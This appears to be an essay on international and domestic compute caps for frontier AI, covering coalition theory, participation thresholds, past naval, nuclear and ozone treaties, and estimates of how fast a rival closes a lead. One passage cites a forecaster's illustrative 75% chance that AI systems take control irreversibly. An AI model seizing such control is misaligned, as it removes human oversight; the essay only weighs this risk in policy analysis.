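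The five-developer example shows why that test can keep agreements small. Suppose the rule has no threshold, and members cap whenever doing so benefits them as a group. If one of five members leaves, the other four still gain by capping, so the one that left gets 12. If one of four members leaves, the remaining three would lose by capping, so they stop and the one that left gets 0. The agreement is therefore stable at four.

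A larger benefit from each cap makes the stable group smaller. If each cap gave everyone 6 instead of 3, two developers would gain by capping together. Each would get 2, while the three outsiders would get 12 each. If all five capped, each would get 20. With fifty developers and a benefit of 3, the stable group would still have four members, and each would get 2, compared with 140 if all fifty capped.

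*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that what counts as small depends on the problem. For some problems three countries are too many, and for others 200 are few enough. That leaves some hope for a cap on compute, because the United States and China have most of it. If one of two parties leaves an agreement, no group remains for it to free-ride on. With three, a country that leaves may still benefit from an agreement between the other two.

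Real treaties are larger than the theory predicts. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, put the average environmental agreement at 25 members, and more than three-quarters have over five. Some of these agreements may require little of their members, and others may punish outsiders, so their size alone doesn't disprove the theory. A treaty to limit AI might also attract more members than the simple payoffs imply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects signatories to press other states to join, since the most serious risks would fall on everyone.

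Many treaties also include a participation threshold, which their drafters call a minimum-participation clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that want to free-ride would bind themselves this way. In their model, countries choose the minimum themselves, and it allows a stable group of only some of them to form. The five developers would have a reason to choose a high minimum if they voted before knowing who would stay out. With a threshold of four and an equal chance of being the outsider, each could expect 4 on average, even if four were certain to sign. With a threshold of five, each would get 5, though a developer confident of being the outsider would vote for four.

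There is less evidence on how well minimum participation clauses work than their wide use suggests. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost all environmental treaties have one, but that little was known about whether they helped countries cooperate. It tested a version in economic experiments in which the players set the minimum themselves.

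When one member leaves, the others may not want to apply a unanimity rule. If one of the five developers leaves, the rule is supposed to lift the other four caps, leaving each of the four with 0. They would get 2 each by lowering the threshold to four and keeping their caps. A developer that foresees this will leave and get 12. A unanimity clause therefore deters departures only if it is slow or difficult to change.

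A penalty on outsiders can have the same effect. In the example, a penalty above 7 would make the fifth developer prefer to sign. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can make every country want to join a treaty once enough others have. But Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A ban on selling chips to outsiders would cost chipmakers sales, so outsiders might doubt that it would last.

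Several agreements could also cover more developers than a single agreement would. Schelling shows that a first group can be too large, because it may leave too few outsiders to form a worthwhile group of their own. Take ten developers with the same payoffs. If four cap together and stay capped, another four could gain by doing the same, bringing the total to eight, but if seven cap first, the remaining three are too few to gain by following. Separate agreements among American and Chinese companies might work this way if each side could rely on the other to keep its cap.

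### Thresholds weighted by compute

The five developers so far are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them stays out, but real developers hold very different amounts of compute. Suppose they hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the total, and the benefit of a cap is proportional to the share of compute it covers. A cap on all compute still gives each developer a benefit of 15, and each developer that caps still loses 10. Members therefore gain only if the cap covers more than two-thirds of the compute.

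With a threshold of four signatures, the rule could take effect without the largest developer. The other four hold 60% of the compute, so each would gain 9 but lose 10, leaving them worse off than with no rule. If the smallest developer stayed out instead, the rule would cover 92% of the compute, and each member would have a net gain of 3.8. A threshold of 70% of compute prevents the outcome where members lose, because no group can reach it without the largest developer. That developer could then use its veto to bargain for a higher cap.

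Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers are more evenly matched, with OpenAI using about 28% of the five companies' combined compute at the end of 2025. Under the same payoffs, a rule that left out OpenAI would give each of the others less than 1, which is barely worth having. The gap would be larger if the rule left out all Chinese developers, or the owners of compute that signatories could rent.

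A rule that worked when its members signed it can fail when newcomers arrive. In Schelling's example, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their vessels and the 10 others make 40. With 120 owners, all of them would have to join to keep the total at 40. He adds that whalers cannot gain from restraint, however many join, if enough others hunt without limit. For a compute cap, the size of the uncapped group could matter more than the number of signatories.

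A percentage threshold is also flawed because capped members stop growing while outsiders don't. If the members hold 75% of compute and the only outsider doubles its holdings, the members' share falls to 60%, and a 70% rule would lapse even though every member had complied. The drafters could avoid this by measuring shares only once, on the day of signing. They might instead want the rule to lapse when the members' share falls, to protect members that an outsider is overtaking, but then they should deliberately choose the share below which it lapses.

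### Paying signatories when the threshold is missed

Tabarrok's solution to the "nobody signs" problem is the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. Suppose the payment is 1 in the five-developer example with a threshold of five. A developer that signs gets 5 if all the others sign and 1 otherwise, while a developer that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore better whatever it expects of the others, and if all five reason this way, the sponsor pays nothing.

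With a threshold of four, the payment removes "nobody signs" as a stable outcome, since even a lone signatory would get 1. But Tabarrok proves that if the threshold is below full membership, exactly the required number sign and the rest free-ride. To get all five developers into a rule that binds at four, the sponsor would need something else, such as a penalty for staying out.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in an experiment that these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Participants in an experiment know fairly well what they stand to gain, but a sponsor of a compute cap would know much less about the developers.

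In Tabarrok's calculations, the effect of this ignorance depends on how people's valuations are distributed. If the sponsor knows only that valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable contract succeeds about half the time. For 100 people whose valuations cluster closely around the middle, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. The forum post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts usually can't raise large sums because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some floor. A compute cap needs far fewer signatories, but the previous section's two-developer game showed how widely developers' valuations could differ. If one of the five would lose by capping, it refuses, and the sponsor must pay the other four even though the cap never takes effect.

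The payment must also exceed the cost of signing. For a developer whose investors expect rapid growth, that cost could be large even if the cap never took effect. Tabarrok assumes a court would enforce the contract, which is plausible for companies in one country but much less so for governments.

### Excuses, deadlock and cheating

Critics of conditional promises suspect that companies use them to avoid doing anything. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's response to a letter that called for slower AI development, but not for compute caps. "It is their company," he wrote. "They could just stop." The letter's supporters had said that no company or country would slow down unilaterally.

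Two papers lend some support to their reluctance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that decide how much of their compute to spend on research. In its model, when one company adopts the lower share that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a voluntary pledge achieves little unless it binds everyone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues similarly that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world any safer.

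These arguments excuse a developer from capping alone, but not from saying exactly what it would accept. A vague promise lets it avoid doing so. The clause in OpenAI's charter about ceasing to compete with another project gives only an example of what a typical trigger "might be", and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that the clause sets no fixed conditions that could later be changed. A promise with names, numbers and a date would let outsiders see who had refused.

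Even a precise promise may be hard to keep. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them committing it years ahead. A developer in that position would need to specify what happens to chips it has already ordered, or keeping to the cap could breach its contracts.

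Another objection is that if everyone waits for everyone else, no one acts. Schelling describes people trapped this way even though they would all prefer to switch together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, similarly finds that both countries racing remains a stable outcome even where restraint by both is possible.

Having developers sign publicly, one after another, can help when a cap takes effect only if all five sign. The fifth will sign if the other four have, because a payoff of 5 is better than 0. The fourth can foresee this and signs too, and so on back to the first. The same procedure backfires with a threshold of four. The first developer can refuse, knowing that the other four must then all sign to get anything, and so collect a payoff of 12. The researchers' pledge would publish running totals for each company under an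 anonymous label, so that signatories could see when the condition was nearly met without exposing themselves.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may sign and then cheat. A threshold protects a developer from being capped alone at the start, but not from a partner that secretly exceeds the limit later. In the example, a developer that cheats while the other four comply gets 12 instead of 5. Barrett treats joining a treaty and complying with it as separate problems, and a treaty has to solve both.

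The usual reply is that a cheat also values the agreement and would destroy it by cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building limits into the chips themselves, argues that major powers would keep to an agreement as long as the advantage they expected from defecting was smaller than the security they would lose when the agreement collapsed. As in the repeated game, the others must be able to respond before the advantage becomes decisive. In the plan that *Agreements Have a Clock* examines, the United States and China pause development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count their chips. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would take less time each year. A compute cap would stop that growth for those who kept to it, though better training methods would still shorten the time a cheat needed.

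Partners also have to decide what counts as cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors with ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then move to focused investigations, closer monitoring, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. If the first irregular chip count ended the agreement, any member could easily escape its commitments. Inspectors may also have to work out whether a cloud provider or its customer was at fault, and whether a government was behind it.

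*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals for a more drastic safeguard, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Members could then carry out the threat quickly, but one member could also stop everyone's AI for reasons unrelated to the cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that countries able to make chips could gradually leave such a system by producing new ones without the built-in controls.

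## What past arms and environmental agreements show about going first

Governments have already tried most of these arrangements on warships, weapons and industrial chemicals. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped each country's warship tonnage, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped each country's use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A halt to nuclear testing leaves every arsenal as large as before, so it is closer to a pause in AI training than to a compute cap.

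### Reciprocal caps on warships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning costly new battleships. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan gave up ships that he listed by name. This conditional commitment included the names and numbers needed to make it workable. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and in return the negotiators let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones.

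*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the limits on large warships that five powers accepted. In London, three of them also accepted limits on smaller warships under the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930).

| Ceiling in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
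|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with larger guns (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | – | – |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | – | – |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | – | – |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | – | – |

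Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage in capital ships, roughly the ratio between the fleets the two countries kept. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual cuts could help Japan by shrinking the American fleet. Japan also gained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases, including those on the American islands in the western Pacific. In 1930 Japan obtained higher ratios, with about 70% of the American total across the four new categories and equality in submarines.

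Similar bargaining over compute would start from a wider gap. If China stayed at ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a ratio of five to three would leave the five big American companies with about 4.7 million, a third of what they own. They would probably demand a great deal in exchange.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty took effect only when all five powers had ratified it, eighteen months after they signed. It did not provide for shipyard inspections. Each country had to tell the others the name, size and keel date of every replacement ship, and battleships took years to build in yards that foreign diplomats could visit or watch. The treaty also barred members from building warships above its size limits for non-members, or transferring their own warships to a foreign navy.

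The Washington Naval Treaty's main gap was in the smaller classes of warship. It limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and it set no total for destroyers or submarines. According to the publisher's summary of *Warships After London* (Pen & Sword), France and Japan built up these classes during the 1920s to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. The London treaty set ceilings on these classes for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept them. A compute cap would probably push developers similarly towards whatever it left out, such as better data and more efficient training methods.

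Because outsiders could still build freely, the London treaty included an escalator clause. This clause, Article 21, let any of the three exceed a ceiling if it judged that new construction by a country outside the ceilings threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how large the increase would be and why, but it didn't need their consent, and they could then raise their own tonnage in proportion. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

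A clause like this could make a compute cap between the United States and China less risky if a third country built large data centres. It would also make it easy for either of them to raise its own limit, since no one else would have to agree that the threat was real. A clause that applied only to new construction would not help against an outsider that caught up through distillation.

The naval treaty system broke down when Japan stopped accepting its ratios. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Under Article XXIII, notice from one member ended the treaty for all members two years later, so every ceiling on capital ships lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement, and the preamble of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) lists only the United States, France and Britain. That treaty dropped the fixed totals.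 According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, its 14-inch limit on battleship guns depended on the other Washington signatories agreeing to it. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. By the mid-1930s, six powers were designing or building new battleships, according to the naval history site Navy General Board.

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly, with two years' notice, but it had concealed some of its shipbuilding. Its heavy cruisers, like Italy's, were well over the permitted 10,000 tons. The battleships it began in 1937 were nearly twice as heavy as the old limit, and foreign navies underestimated their size for years. Observers could count ships far more easily than estimate their weight. Inspectors of a compute cap might likewise count the chips correctly but misjudge their speed.

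### Going first without a deal

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks of biological weapons and keep only defensive research, whatever other countries did. This did little to weaken the country militarily, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be much use on a battlefield. They also feared that poorer countries would copy such cheap weapons.

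The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect in 1975, after ratification by 22 governments, which had to include the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly enlarged its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

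The American renunciation probably made the treaty easier to reach, but it didn't end the Soviet programme, and it may not even have convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. A unilateral cap on compute could meet the same disbelief unless the developer let outsiders check that it was keeping to the cap. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because its security didn't depend on germ weapons, but an AI developer whose rival secretly exceeded a cap would fall behind in its main business.

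The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to continue the halt if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and that it couldn't adequately verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

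The Americans had little doubt that Soviet testing had stopped, but they wanted to go on testing more than they wanted a joint halt. In the two-developer game, they correspond to a developer that prefers not to cap even when the other does. More transparency couldn't have changed that preference. An AI developer that proves it has capped its compute might therefore still find no one willing to follow.

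Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and this time the United States followed. Congress voted for a moratorium the next year, and the last US test took place in September 1992. The Cold War had ended, so the United States had much less need of new warheads. Moscow also gave up less by stopping than it had before, because Semipalatinsk, the site of 456 Soviet tests, had closed in August 1991 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

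The United States went first on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that it would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced matching steps on 5 October. A coup attempt in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads, so each wanted short-range weapons locked up whatever the other did. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved, which left many of these weapons with no purpose.

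This method was fast, whereas a treaty on the same weapons could have taken years. But neither side accepted inspections, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had completed its part. The case supports going first when the rival is already inclined to stop and only needs a prompt. It offers little evidence about how a rival that still wants the capped item would respond.

### Two treaties with participation thresholds

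Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In the late 1970s, before any treaty limited them, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway each banned most of their uses in spray cans on its own. World production of CFCs dipped, then grew again in the 1980s as other uses expanded. In 1986 the main American industry group came out in favour of an international limit, partly because the earlier ban had made its members fear that the United States would again restrict them and not their foreign competitors.

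The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, first froze each industrial country's consumption at its 1986 level and then halved it in stages. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption had ratified it. It didn't require any particular country to ratify. Because the drafters fixed the base year, outsiders couldn't push the members' share back below two-thirds by expanding production. The treaty took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989, with members accounting for about 82% of consumption.

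The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and they later restricted imports of products containing them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for their conversion to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

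Even the Montreal Protocol had a serious breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Scientists could detect the breach by measuring the atmosphere, but about six years passed before anyone reported it.

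The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter rule. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. The list covers states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an account of the treaty's first thirty years in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. As of September 2026, The Korea Times counted 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 were still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

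India objected from the start to the list of countries that must ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before it takes effect, because the list put pressure on a country that had refused to sign. It blocked agreement on the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Each refusal gives the other holdouts a reason to wait, as the theory of unanimity rules predicts. Countries that have joined can also leave easily. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) notes that a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

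Testing has almost stopped all the same. States carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and just over ten after it, the last by North Korea in 2017. Much of the decline came from voluntary moratoria. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, Moscow has openly made its own conditional, promising not to test as long as the United States refrains. The condition is fairly clear, since it names one country and a nuclear explosion is a fairly definite event, but the promise is fragile. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would resume testing to keep level with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly, though both deny it.

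The test ban's monitoring network is already operating, although the treaty is not yet in force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing to run the test ban, lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 at the end of 2025. China and the United States both host stations, although neither has ratified the treaty. In an interview with Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the body's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network could detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty also bans smaller explosions, but on-site inspections of suspicious cases, which could help settle accusations like Trump's, cannot begin until the missing ratifications bring it into force.

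The drafters of a compute threshold could avoid this by starting chip counts and inspections at signature and making only the cap wait for the threshold. They could also choose a rule like the Montreal Protocol's over a list of named parties, so that no single small holder of computing power could block the cap.

### What separated the limits that lasted

| Limit | Could others see a breach? | Harm from a partner's cheating | Penalty for outsiders | Result |
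|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922–36 | Number of large ships, yes; true weight, poorly | Built up over years | Members couldn't supply them | Held until Japan gave notice |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Very poorly | Limited, because of nuclear deterrence | None | A treaty, and a secret Soviet programme |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Yes, except for small tests | Limited | None | United States kept testing |
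| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Limited | None | Matched in eight days, completion uncertain |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Yes, with a delay | Small for any one member | Loss of trade | Every country joined |
| Nuclear tests, from 1996 | Above about 500 tons | Limited, for states with tested weapons | None | Not in force, few tests |

Six cases can't establish a rule, and historians could choose others, but these do count against some simple claims about going first. Visibility wasn't enough to make a rival follow, since the United States could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985 and still refused to stop. Governments also signed the biological weapons treaty with almost no means of checking each other. Visibility mattered most for keeping a limit once members had accepted it. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for two decades under the treaty,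 while the CFC-11 emissions fell soon after scientists reported them.

Countries made several of these first moves because they had little to lose if others cheated. The United States gave up germ weapons, and both it and the Soviet Union gave up short-range nuclear weapons, when those weapons had lost much of their value. Hughes offered to give up ships that were still valuable, but only if other countries gave up ships too. No country in the six cases unilaterally and permanently gave up something it regarded as central to its power. That is the strongest historical reason to doubt that a country would cap its compute alone if its leaders saw AI as central to its power.

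Of these agreements, only the ozone treaty imposed strong penalties on outsiders, and it is the only one that every country joined. Its members also paid poorer countries to join, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. All three factors could have contributed to the treaty's success, and a single case can't separate their effects.

### Where compute differs

Compute is in some ways easier to control than weapons were. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. A group that included the chipmakers could deny chips to outsiders, much as the ozone treaty's members cut off trade. The threat would be weaker against China, which makes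 some of its own chips.

Chips are easier to hide than warships, though. Scher and colleagues propose banning large training runs and research leading to superintelligence, rather than capping each entity's computing power. To enforce the ban, they would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far less than a warship, and would fit in a small room. A cap of a million H100-equivalents per company wouldn't require searching for such small clusters, since a company would have to hide a very large number of chips to gain much by cheating.

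A compute agreement would also become outdated quickly. The 1922 treaty scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical change. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a developer would need less than 1/6,000 of the original amount after eight years. The treaty also required two years' notice to withdraw, which would be far too long for a partner waiting to respond. At the recent growth rate, quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, rise about sixfold in two years. A compute cap would need reviews perhaps every few months, and each review would give members a chance to reopen the ratios.

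Unlike battleships or germ weapons, chips have large civilian uses. CFCs did too, but manufacturers could replace them with other chemicals, and no comparable substitute for chips is ready. A cap would therefore limit a growing industry that voters and investors depend on.

Compute caps may also involve different parties. Governments made all these agreements and owned most of the items they limited, whereas private companies own most AI compute. The closest precedent for a company going first is DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, which announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out. By then, governments had already signed the treaty that would bind its competitors, and DuPont was developing replacements.

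## How much ground a country would lose by capping alone: estimates and observed effects

Governments that gave up weapons alone could mostly tolerate being wrong about their rivals. Whether the United States could take that risk by capping its compute alone depends on how long its lead in AI would last. Suppose the lead is six months, and a cap halves the US rate of progress while its rival keeps advancing at the original US rate. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the rival catches up after 12 months. If the rival slows to three-quarters of that rate because it has less to copy, the gap shrinks by a quarter of a month every month, and the rival catches up after 24 months.

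The time to parity is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds. The table applies this to a six-month lead. The last column shows how much the slowdown has delayed the leader's most advanced AI by the time of parity.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Months to parity | Delay by then, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Full | 6 | 6 |
| Half | Full | 12 | 6 |
| Zero | Half | 12 | 12 |
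| Half | Three-quarters | 24 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | Seven-eighths | 48 | 12 |

In the first two rows, the leader's slowdown doesn't affect the rival, so the leader can delay its own progress by exactly its lead, whether it halts or only slows. In the other three, the rival slows half as much as the leader, which doubles the available delay to a year. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay.

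A developer whose compute is capped can still progress by improving its methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, or about fourfold a year. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these multiply what a developer can do by about 12 each year. If equal multiplications bring equal progress, a developer that froze its compute and kept improving its methods would move at about 44% of its former speed. A rival six months behind and moving at full speed would catch up in just under 11 months. If the freeze also halved the rate at which methods improved, the capped developer would move at about 22% of its former speed, and the rival would catch up in less than eight months. OpenAI's compute grew unusually fast, and a company whose compute had been growing more slowly would lose less from a freeze.

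### The AI Futures Project's estimate

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that American researchers discovered, so a halt would leave them with less to copy.

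If China took a year to close a six-month gap, that would imply it moves at half speed on its own. Closing a four-month gap in a year would imply a third of full speed, and an eight-month gap two-thirds. If China slowed by half as much as the United States in a partial slowdown, an American developer at half speed would face a rival at three-quarters speed, as in the 24-month example.

The group offers both estimates as judgements and gives no measurements to support them. It spent most of a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. It also thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by pacing alone, while an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades.

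Its domestic proposal limits how companies divide their compute, not how much they have. The simplest version is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used that share to improve its own models would pay for the work and have to share the results with competitors. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check the percentages.

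By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, this split would have left the five leading American developers with about 305,000 of their 6.1 million H100-equivalents for capability work. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as using another 5% of the computing power for capability work, which raises the effective figure to 610,000. ChinaTalk's central estimate gives Chinese firms 2.8 million for all purposes, so they would have needed to use only 22% of that for capability work to match the five American developers. But the American companies could have bought more chips.

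The group tested the split in its own forecasting model, assuming that the rule started once AI could fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Most of the extra time from a fixed split came while the systems were still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger AI can help with safety research. It also tested a rule that let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Progress under this rule was faster than under the split at lower levels of capability and slower at higher ones.

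The value of a year of delay depends on how much it reduces the danger. In the group's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI systems would take control irreversibly. Strict regulation could cut that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For someone who put the starting risk at 5%, the same year could lower it by at most five percentage points, and they might reasonably not want to give up the lead for that.

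The group also questions whether racing would preserve the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government, so China might steal the most capable systems soon after the companies build them. If the companies slowed capability work and rapidly improved their security, the United States could end up further ahead when AI becomes most powerful. This argument depends on companies using the time to improve security, which a compute cap alone wouldn't require.

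### Estimating the lead from compute

In the 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimated the American lead from chips instead of models. He put the advantage in compute at tenfold, worth one to two years of progress. The essay responds to the fear that safety regulation would let China win, and it doesn't discuss compute caps. The laws he considered mainly required companies to disclose safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that these laws and the next round of proposals would add 1–2% to the cost of training. That would reduce the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold, a loss of three to six days at his rate.

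At the same rate, a serious cap would set the United States back much further. If a tenfold difference in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, halving American compute would eventually set the country back about four to seven months. Reducing the five largest American owners from 14 million H100-equivalents to a national ceiling of 3 million would set it back eight to 16 months, at least as much as the whole lead that the AI Futures Project estimates.

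Alexander's rate is consistent with recent growth, since OpenAI would take about 20 months to increase its compute tenfold at its recent pace. But at Alexander's rate, the five-to-one American advantage implied by ChinaTalk's estimate should be worth eight to 17 months, while the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight. Copying could account for some of the difference. American compute is also divided among competing companies that repeat much of each other's work, so the national total overstates what any one of them can put into a model.

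Alexander thought that chip sales threatened the American lead far more than safety rules did. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add about 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. These figures compare a year's additions, not total holdings. If the ratio of total holdings fell from ten to two, the United States would lose eight to 17 months at his rate, about the same as if it cut its own compute to a fifth. A country that capped itself and also relaxed its export controls would lose time in both ways.

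### Research under a cap

A compute ratio leaves out improvements in training methods. Barnett's catalogue of 36 such improvements suggests that they would largely continue under a cap. Nine of them took a negligible number of operations to develop. The hardware used to develop published improvements has grown about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. A company capped at a million H100s could run a thousand projects of that size at once if it did nothing else.

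Barnett also expects American export controls to do little to slow this research in rival countries, since their existing hardware is probably enough for it. Under a unilateral cap, both sides would therefore keep improving their methods, and the capped side would mainly lose the ability to apply those methods to ever larger models. If the capped side's discoveries leaked, they would help the uncapped side more, because it would have more chips.

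His evidence is better for small experiments than for how a leading company uses its compute. He counted only methods for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. An improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and his totals often miss the later experiments that test this. A cap well above 1,000 H100s could still slow a company by limiting how many ideas it could test at full size. The 44% speed calculated above assumes that methods would improve as fast as before, so it is probably too high for a strict cap.

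### Whether a lost lead can be regained

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Resuming full speed would stop the gap from closing, but it wouldn't restore the lead already lost. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to move 25% faster than China for two years to regain a six-month lead.

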